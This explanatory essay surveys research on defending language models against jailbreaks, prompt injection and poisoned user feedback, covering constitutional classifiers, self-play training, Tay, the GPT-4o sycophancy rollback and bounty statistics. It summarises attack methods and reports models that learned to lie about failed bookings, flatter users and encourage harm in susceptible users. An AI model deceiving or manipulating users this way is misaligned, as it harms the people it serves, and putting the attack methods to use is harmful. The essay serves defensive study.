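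Retraining defences on successful attacks predates today's chatbots. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained it after every 1,000 successful messages, for three rounds. As a control, they trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a classifier.

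The workers could score up to five points by fooling the classifier, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the classifier was getting harder to fool.

The third round's messages also give a fairly good test of new attacks. The classifier from the first repair had seen none of them and scored 32.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed messages and false alarms. The control scored 13.7, despite having three times as many new offensive examples. However, the version from the second repair had missed all of the third round's messages. Since the older version caught some of them, the second repair must have undone part of the first one's improvement.

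Training on attacks also increased false alarms. On the original test set of Wikipedia comments, 85% of those the first classifier flagged were offensive. After three repairs, the figure was 71%, compared with 82% for the control.

Dinan and colleagues then let workers write their messages as replies in a conversation, where a harmless-looking answer can be cruel in context. The workers' average score rose again to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. That classifier had improved mostly on single messages. Training on these conversations helped, especially when the classifier could read the earlier messages as well as the last one.

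Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group of crowdworkers wrote examples without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 examples. Experts wrote the test examples, about 1,000 in total, also without a model.

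Training on ordinary examples worked best for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on new attacks after every update made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples. The model trained on attacks against a fixed target fell between the two.

All the examples concerned the same ten paragraphs. On two test sets drawn from elsewhere, all three models did about as well as the model they had started from. Training on continued attacks therefore improved performance on examples about those ten paragraphs, including examples that nobody had written to fool a model, but not on other texts.

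### Rapid response to a single example

An operator facing a new jailbreak can't wait for 20 rounds of data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence could learn from one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model turned each example into about 1,000 variants, and the researchers compared five ways of using them. Retraining the safety classifier that screened users' messages worked best.

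Training the classifier on six families of attack reduced the attack success rate across three models, all now old, by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies. The reduction was 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies, such as the same trick in a different code. Every altered attack still belonged to one of the six families, so neither figure measures how well the classifier would handle a new family.

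The generated variants accounted for much of the gain. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time after training on the full set of variants, compared with about 12% when the researchers filled the training set with copies of the original examples instead. Another method, which blocked messages containing certain text patterns, also did well on the known strategies but lost much more of its advantage on altered ones, which is consistent with memorisation.

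Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to match the original's refusal rate on harmless messages, so extra strictness doesn't explain the result. But they took the harmless messages for both training and this check from the same collection of chats, so the classifier might block more legitimate requests from users who write differently from the people in those chats.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closer to testing a seventh family. The researchers kept retraining a detector on jailbreaks from 2023 as they appeared, then tested it on automatically generated attacks of kinds it had not seen. A separate monitoring method, which tries to isolate the adversarial part of a message, caught four times as many of these attacks as the detector did. Continual retraining had taught the detector about past attacks but had not prepared it well for unfamiliar ones.

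Anthropic's success rate for the classifier it trained after the Amazon bypass is also a result for a known attack.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies a game in which players attack each other's AI defences with prompt injections and can change their own defence after a breach. Attacks from the family that had caused a breach succeeded against the victim 52% of the time before the victim changed their defence and 22% afterwards. Over the same periods, the success rate of the same families against other players went from 25% to 26%.

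Where the researchers could compare the same victim before and after a repair, the success rate of attacks against the victim fell by 24.5 percentage points more than the rate against other players. This makes it unlikely that the attackers had simply become worse. But the victims were chosen because an attack had just beaten them, so their starting rate was likely to be unusually high, and the repairs left them only slightly safer than everyone else. The players had also changed their instructions, access code or model, none of which requires training on attacks.

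### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers found that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in other settings. For example, training on ordinary text might not protect it when the task involves computer code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the system should allow and forbid. The rules allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals.

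A language model used the rules to write thousands of harmless and harmful questions and answers. The researchers translated and reworded these, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and had an automated attacker write more. They then trained one classifier to read users' messages and another to read the model's answer as it appeared, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. This method lets a developer train a defence before anyone has attacked the system, and update the rules when a new danger appears.

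In the first large human test, 183 active participants spent more than a combined 3,000 hours looking for one technique that would make a guarded model answer ten dangerous questions. None succeeded, despite rewards of up to $15,000. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, so the result is poor evidence of how robust a usable product would be.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a less restrictive version. On automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The tests included attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It rose more for chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

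The 86% is the rate for the same model without the classifiers, which is a good control for whether the classifiers work but doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating it. The researchers varied the number of ways they transformed the training examples, including jailbreak techniques, while holding the false-refusal rate fixed. More variety generally produced a better classifier, but some of the transformations were ordinary translations and paraphrases, so attacks account for only part of that gain.

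Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Unlike real attackers, participants had an automated grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. The challenge therefore measured how long a fixed defence lasted, and it gave Anthropic material for improving the classifiers.

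### What the 2026 generation changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the first-generation classifiers. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately. They could also make the model disguise its answer, so that the classifier that read only the answer failed to flag it.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the user's message. They found their existing input classifier could do this without special training. The attacks were useful mainly for showing the engineers what to redesign. A supplier could learn something similar from the shop's transcripts without training a model on them.

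The exchange classifier used a lot of compute, so later versions began with a check that used less. In the final system, a small probe reads the guarded model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

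| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

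The fall in cost is large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence that the final system is harder to break.

Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% reduction in refusals by comparing the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In the 2026 paper's own measurements, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refused slightly more often than the two versions before it.

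Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Earlier in the programme, no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Better base models could also explain some of the progress. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and the last two used classifiers built from newer models. The target questions and rewards changed too. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. But the newer classifiers could still have contributed, and the 2025 paper found that larger classifiers were more robust when trained on the same data.

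Even the first step in the table changes two things at once. The exchange classifier reads answers in context, and it uses a larger model to read them than the first generation did. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to give the first generation an equally large answer classifier and attack both systems in the same way.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

A developer can automate most of the repair loop by training an attacker model and a defender model against each other. Whenever the defender learns to stop an attack, the attacker has to find another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model for both roles:

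1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it as an attack. It disguises a harmful request, and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The same model, now the defender, replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A judge decides whether the request and the reply were harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The attacker earns a reward for getting harmful help or causing a false refusal. The defender earns one for avoiding both.

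Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the defender gives a safe reply to every attack once neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The proof relies on the defender always being able to refuse, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. In practice, training stopped well before that point.

The experiment's control is a defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which is now old. The training of both versions also included ordinary conversation. The first three rows show attack success rates on public collections of disguised harmful requests.

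| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildJailbreak) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

On two of the three collections, training the model against itself helped more than training it on fixed attacks. It also increased false refusals, so greater caution could explain part of the difference. On another test of harmless requests, however, the two trained versions scored nearly the same.

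The variety of attacks probably explains much of the benefit. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender was also learning, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

The researchers also tested the models against automated attacks not used in training. One of these, X-Teaming, plans an attack over several turns, although the models had trained only on single exchanges. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 88% to 80% and 88% to 62% on two smaller models. The gains therefore carried over to multi-turn conversations, but most attacks still succeeded. These tests compared the trained models only with the originals, so they can't show whether training on fixed attacks would have worked as well.

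*MTSA* (2025) proposes updating an attacker and a defender alternately, using multi-turn dialogues from the start and rewarding the attacker for variety. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proposes training the attacker and defender together as two separate models. It argues that their rewards shouldn't be exact opposites, because attackers and defenders have different goals.

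A defence that stops harmful replies can still be a poor one if it makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence called LLM-LAT, it stopped nearly all harmful replies. But on one test of harmless requests, it reduced the share that a small Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### How well the studies isolate the gain

The table checks the main results against three requirements of the controlled test for gain.

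| Result | Held-out attacks | Equal false refusals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Partly, in later rounds | No, false alarms rose | Yes, ordinary training data |
| Wallace and colleagues | New examples, but no gain on other texts | Not a safety task | Yes, ordinary training data |
| Peng and colleagues | Only altered versions of known strategies | Yes, on similar chats | Yes, for the effect of generated variants |
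| Sharma and colleagues, improved version | Yes | Close, except in chemistry | The same model without classifiers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes, from human attackers | Close | No, several things changed at once |
| Liu and colleagues, single messages | Yes | No, on one of two tests | Yes, training on fixed attacks |
| Liu and colleagues, several turns | Yes | Not matched | Only the original model |

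The studies suggest that training on attacks helps systems resist similar attacks. The evidence that it protects against new kinds of attack is more mixed, and usually comes from small or old models. None of the results in the table covers users in crisis, or tests a defence against someone who returns over several days and builds on what the system remembers.

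## How learning from users can make a system worse

Suppose a customer talks the shop's assistant into giving half off and then clicks the thumbs-up button. If a judge labels the conversation a failure, as in the repair loop, the assistant can learn to refuse similar requests. But if the supplier trains the assistant directly on customers' ratings, the same conversation counts as a success, and the assistant learns to give more discounts.

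In the second case, the manipulator has influenced the training signal, the information that determines which behaviour training encourages. Users can do this without intending to harm the system, since honest customers also like discounts. A system can also learn from users without ratings, by copying their phrases or storing what they tell it.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would supposedly get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to individuals. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some racist, sexist or antisemitic.

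BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes how users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay. One person tried and failed to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, then succeeded with a game in which the bot repeated whatever a user wrote. Onlookers noticed and joined in, and word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Tay had some filters for vulgarity but little protection against a crowd working together.

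It is unclear whether learning corrupted Tay, the Microsoft chatbot often cited as an example, because a bot can repeat a slur on command without having learned anything. Microsoft's statements support both explanations. Fortune (2016) quoted one that began "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Another, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a security blog post, argues that Tay's repeating game was a scripted rule left over from an older open-source chatbot library, but this is an outsider's analysis of a system whose code Microsoft controlled.

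Copying doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies, however. Tay denied the Holocaust in answer to a direct question, and *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes an offensive reply that its reporter got with little provocation. Tay might have learned such replies from users that day, or from the public data Microsoft had trained it on before launch. It would be better evidence of learning from users if Tay's answers to polite strangers got worse over the day.

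Microsoft had some reason for confidence because it had released similar bots in China and Japan without comparable trouble. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that developers have an extra duty of care when software changes in response to the public.

### Learning from helpers and trolls

A developer who wants to learn from the public has to separate useful feedback from sabotage. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of doing this with simulated users. They assigned each user about ten messages that crowdworkers had written for Dinan and colleagues' study of offensive language. Each user labelled their messages "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls.

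A standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Other kinds marked everything as safe, marked everything as unsafe, or labelled carelessly. A "gaslight" troll sent only offensive messages that were hard to recognise as offensive, and marked them all as safe.

The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these labelled messages and tested it on 1,000 messages with correct labels. Before the final training, most of the filters looked for suspicious labels by training models on part of the data and checking whether they agreed with users' labels on the rest. A filter could then act on single labels, on whole users or on both. The softest user-based filter gave each label the score

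α · f + (1 − α) · g

where *f* measures how far the model agrees with that label, *g* is its average agreement with the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. It removed labels that scored below a threshold.

The table gives error rates, with mistakes on safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. The last column shows how much of the avoidable damage from standard trolls each method repaired. A score of 100% means the method did as well as perfect removal of the trolls' data.

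| Method | Helpers only | With standard trolls | With gaslight trolls | Damage repaired (standard trolls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 0% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 29% | 35% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% | 52% |
| Blend users' labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% | 35% |
| Remove suspicious users and labels | 5% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
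| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 100% |

A user's record clearly helps to filter out bad data, but removing all of a suspicious user's data also loses the correct labels that even trolls sometimes give. In the standard case, only 54% of the examples that the best filter removed were troll examples.

No filter did better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. This is probably because these filters rely on the model's predictions, and gaslight trolls choose messages that models misclassify. When a troll labels an offensive message safe and the model does too, the troll appears reliable.

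Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. The soft user score again found poor-quality messages better than judging each message separately did. But all these tests assume that a troll keeps one identity, and a person with twenty accounts would leave only a short record on each. The researchers trained each classifier only once, so their results can't show whether errors build up when a system keeps learning from its users.

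### The GPT-4o flattery update

Learning from users can make a system worse even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that score well. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

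The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, so relying on it for the release decision couldn't correct a bias it had introduced in training.

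By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update changed several things at once, so readers cannot tell from either account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, a reply that earns a thumbs-up from a user in crisis can be the wrong one for that user.

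### Models that target the most susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now old, on the approval of simulated users. When a ticket-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

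The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users receptive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Its average reward was

0.98 · A + 0.02 · B

where *A* is the average approval from ordinary users and *B* is the approval from susceptible ones. If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would lower *A* and cost more than it gained. But the conversations included clues about each user's character, so the model could raise *B* without touching *A*. Making the susceptible group smaller reduces the gain but doesn't remove the incentive.

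Adding safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

A language model supplied the approval instead of real users, so the study can't show how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback is enough. The GPT-4o episode makes that assumption plausible, although OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether the model flattered some users more than others.

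### Planting false content through ratings

An attacker can also use the rating buttons deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with no special access, who gets a model to make false statements and then approves them. They trained the small model Zephyr-7B on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. When the model had to choose between two answers about an imaginary animal, it chose the false one as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

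Poisoned ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects do little to counteract them.

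The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In a preliminary experiment, it stated the planted falsehood in only 16% of answers, even though half of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. Bad programming habits were easier to plant. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming questions. A second training method produced much smaller effects, and commercial developers may have filters that the study couldn't test. The results give good reason to distrust dilution as a defence, but they are weak evidence that one person could change what ChatGPT tells everyone.

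### Planting false content through memory

An attacker who plants a false memory can do damage as soon as the next conversation, without waiting for retraining. The damage is usually narrower than damage done through retraining, because most memories affect one user or agent. The wholesale customer who plants a false claim about herself is one example, but most recent research concerns outsiders who plant the memory through a document or web page.

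Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found that companies were already hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember them favourably. They counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many later recommendations changed.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got assistants to store invented facts about their users. At worst, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 95%. Those figures cover only storage, and a false memory does harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is designed to test whether that happens, by planting the memory and then running ordinary tasks with no further help from the attacker.

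Memory features that make an agent more convenient can also make it less safe. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover these attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on dedicated defences.

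### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed updates | Users changing the system within hours, as people believed they did with Tay | Real faults also stay unfixed for longer |
| Weighting users by reliability | Repeat trolls having as much influence as helpers | The system may ignore honest people with unusual views |
| Review of feedback | Training on approval of an obviously bad reply | Staff time, less privacy, and the reviewers' own biases |
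| Tests before release | An update that spreads flattery or false claims | Slower releases, and more tests to maintain |
| Rollback | A bad update staying in use | Users lose the update's improvements too |

Delaying training on user feedback helps only if someone uses the time to check for problems. Hillel and colleagues' attack works on models that developers update periodically, so the poisoned ratings could remain in the data until the next update. Tests need to cover the behaviour that users are rewarding. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some users, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

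Rollback restores the model but can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. It also leaves false memories in place unless the operator deletes them separately.

Weighting feedback by reliability can also do less visible harm by excluding valid complaints from a minority of users. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers use screen readers and give a thumbs-down to replies full of pictures, while everyone else likes those replies. A filter that treats users as unreliable when they often disagree with the model's predictions could discard most of these complaints, and the assistant would get worse for those customers.

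Ju and colleagues' results can't show how seriously filters silence honest dissenters, because every helper in the simulation agreed with the official labels. Even so, with no trolls present, several filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6% by discarding good data. Reviewers could look for groups of rejected users who make the same complaint, but coordinated trolls do this too, so a person would have to read what each group says.

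### When user pressure helps

The cases suggest three conditions under which learning from users is likely to improve a system:

1. Someone other than the user decides whether the reply was good, and has enough information to judge.
2. No small group can change the system's behaviour just by supplying more feedback.
3. Before release, the operator tests for the behaviour that users were encouraging.

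| Case | Independent judgement | Limit on small groups | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair loop with labelled attacks | Yes | Yes, if the developer selects the data | Yes | Better against similar attacks |
| Tay | No | No | Apparently not | Offensive posts, perhaps partly learned |
| Helpers and trolls, best filter | Partly, from a model | Partly | Yes, in the experiment | Good recovery, except from gaslight trolls |
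| GPT-4o update | Partly, from other rewards | Unknown | No | Flattery, then rollback |
| Williams and colleagues | No, before filtering | No | No | Manipulation of susceptible users |
| Hillel and colleagues | No | No | No | False claims and insecure code |

The first condition probably matters most. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have arisen without a small group of attackers, and limiting each user's influence wouldn't have helped if millions of people sincerely preferred being flattered. Independent judgement can also fail when the judge shares the model's blind spot, as with gaslight trolls.

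Ratings are still useful for finding conversations to review. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At the shop, a thumbs-down might mean that the assistant was rude or that it correctly refused a discount, so someone should read the conversation before the supplier trains on it.

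## What an unsuccessful attack campaign proves

Before releasing an update to the shop's assistant, the supplier might pay skilled testers to attack it for a week. If none of them gets a discount, the supplier may want to call the assistant robust. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The testers were as able as the people who will attack the released system.
2. They had the same access to it and as much time.
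3. They adapted their attacks to its defences.
4. They tried to cause every kind of harm that matters.

If any of these is false, real attackers may succeed where the testers failed. Showing that a system is weak is much easier, because one reproducible success is enough.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In published research, the third premise is often false. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers usually tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a generic automated attack with a small budget. They therefore attacked 12 published defences again, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. They used four kinds of search:

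- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would make the forbidden output likelier.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, then keeps the best results and repeats.
- Human red-teamers write an attack, watch what happens and revise it.

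The table gives the highest success rate reported for the automated attacks on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model's attention | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
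| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate filters that flag suspicious text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Another such filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions taken | 95% |

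Earlier tests had made most of these defences look nearly perfect. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% against the same benchmark's standard attacks. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and full knowledge of it raised that rate to 95%.

More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Together they beat all 40 challenges, which covered a range of defences and models. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. That comparison favours the people because it sets the combined results of hundreds of them against those of one program.

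The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because the defences had different tasks and faced different attacks. Ten of the twelve defences, and the whole human competition, concerned prompt injection, so most of the evidence is about planted text rather than persistent users. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defences without the monitoring and account bans of a deployed system. The results still show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones.

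### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. Leading conferences published one defence after another, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Adding a detector for altered images didn't solve the problem, because attackers could fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

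Training on a fixed set of altered images did not protect models against new alterations. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the current model at every step, and only against the kinds of attack it included. This supports training attackers and defenders together, but suggests that the gains may be narrow.

In one respect, the comparison with image defences makes failed campaigns against language models look even less informative. Algorithms that needed little compute could break image defences better than any person could, so a thorough automated test covered much of the danger. In 2025, human experts still regularly found attacks on language models that automated methods missed. Automation has since improved, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the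 best-defended systems.

### The attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers have long made this assumption, because a bad defence can look good when the attacker has little computing power. They want to know whether the defence works at all, rather than how long it lasts. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing an infeasible amount of computation, as cryptography does, but not if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break it in a day.

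Real attackers have limited budgets. They pay for their attempts, risk losing their accounts and leave evidence for monitoring systems. The reinforcement-learning attack made 160 attempts on each target, in 32 sessions of five, and an operator might well notice the failures. The search attack also received the filters' confidence scores, which few commercial products would show to a user. Anthropic defends Fable 5 partly on these grounds. It says that complete protection is probably impossible, but that its classifiers make jailbreaks costly to produce and other layers limit the damage from those that succeed.

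This is a good reply for a system that imposes those limits, but a shop that lets visitors chat anonymously can't ban them effectively. The reply is also weaker for reusable jailbreaks, since one patient attacker can find one and share it with everyone else. The supplier would learn most from testing both the filter alone, with a generous attack budget, and the whole system, with the limits that customers face.

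### The statistics of finding nothing

Even a campaign that satisfied all four premises would leave some uncertainty. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

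If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%, or 3 divided by the number of attempts. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 300 failures aren't enough to show that.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
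| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A 1% risk per attempt might be acceptable to a shop that faces ten attempts a year, but it would allow about 10,000 successes against a product that faces a million.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but testers' attempts rarely are. If 30 people each try ten versions of an idea of their own, the campaign may have tested closer to 30 ideas than 300. Thirty independent failures give an upper bound of about 10% on the attack success rate.

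A bigger problem is that attackers can learn from their failures. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the attacker model did badly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester who stopped early would have recorded a run of failures and calculated a reassuring bound on the success rate. That bound would apply only to attempts like the early ones, but an adaptive attacker uses what those attempts revealed to change the later ones.

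A more useful question may be how likely the campaign was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose the shop's owner is 90% sure that the assistant has a serious weakness, and a campaign with an 80% chance of finding it finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the owner should then be 64% sure. If the campaign had only a 20% chance of finding the weakness, the owner should still be 88% sure.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, but the supplier can estimate them by giving the same testers a second system with a known weakness. If the testers miss that weakness too, their failure to break the new assistant is very weak evidence that it is robust.

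### The Fable 5 bounty

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Details in the system card make this result less impressive than it sounds, though other results there are more persuasive.

Most of the hours went into attacking Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. In the public part of the bounty, run with the security firm Gray Swan, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, from which Anthropic estimated the hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

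If attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.15% for the private submissions and 0.003% per attempt for finding a universal jailbreak in the public part. But 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many of them were probably quick variations on the same ideas. The upper bound on the success rate of a new idea must therefore be much higher.

The bounty also only partly satisfied the four premises. Some participants may have been as skilled as serious attackers, but verification requirements and a short schedule limited how much testing Fable 5 received. Participants could write their own system prompts and get help from other models, but they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They also had no access to the API, which Fable 5's paying customers can use to send requests automatically from programs.

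All the tasks concerned cyberattacks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system, so the bounty provides no evidence about biological weapons or users in crisis. It also provides little evidence about the shop, because Anthropic says these classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware.

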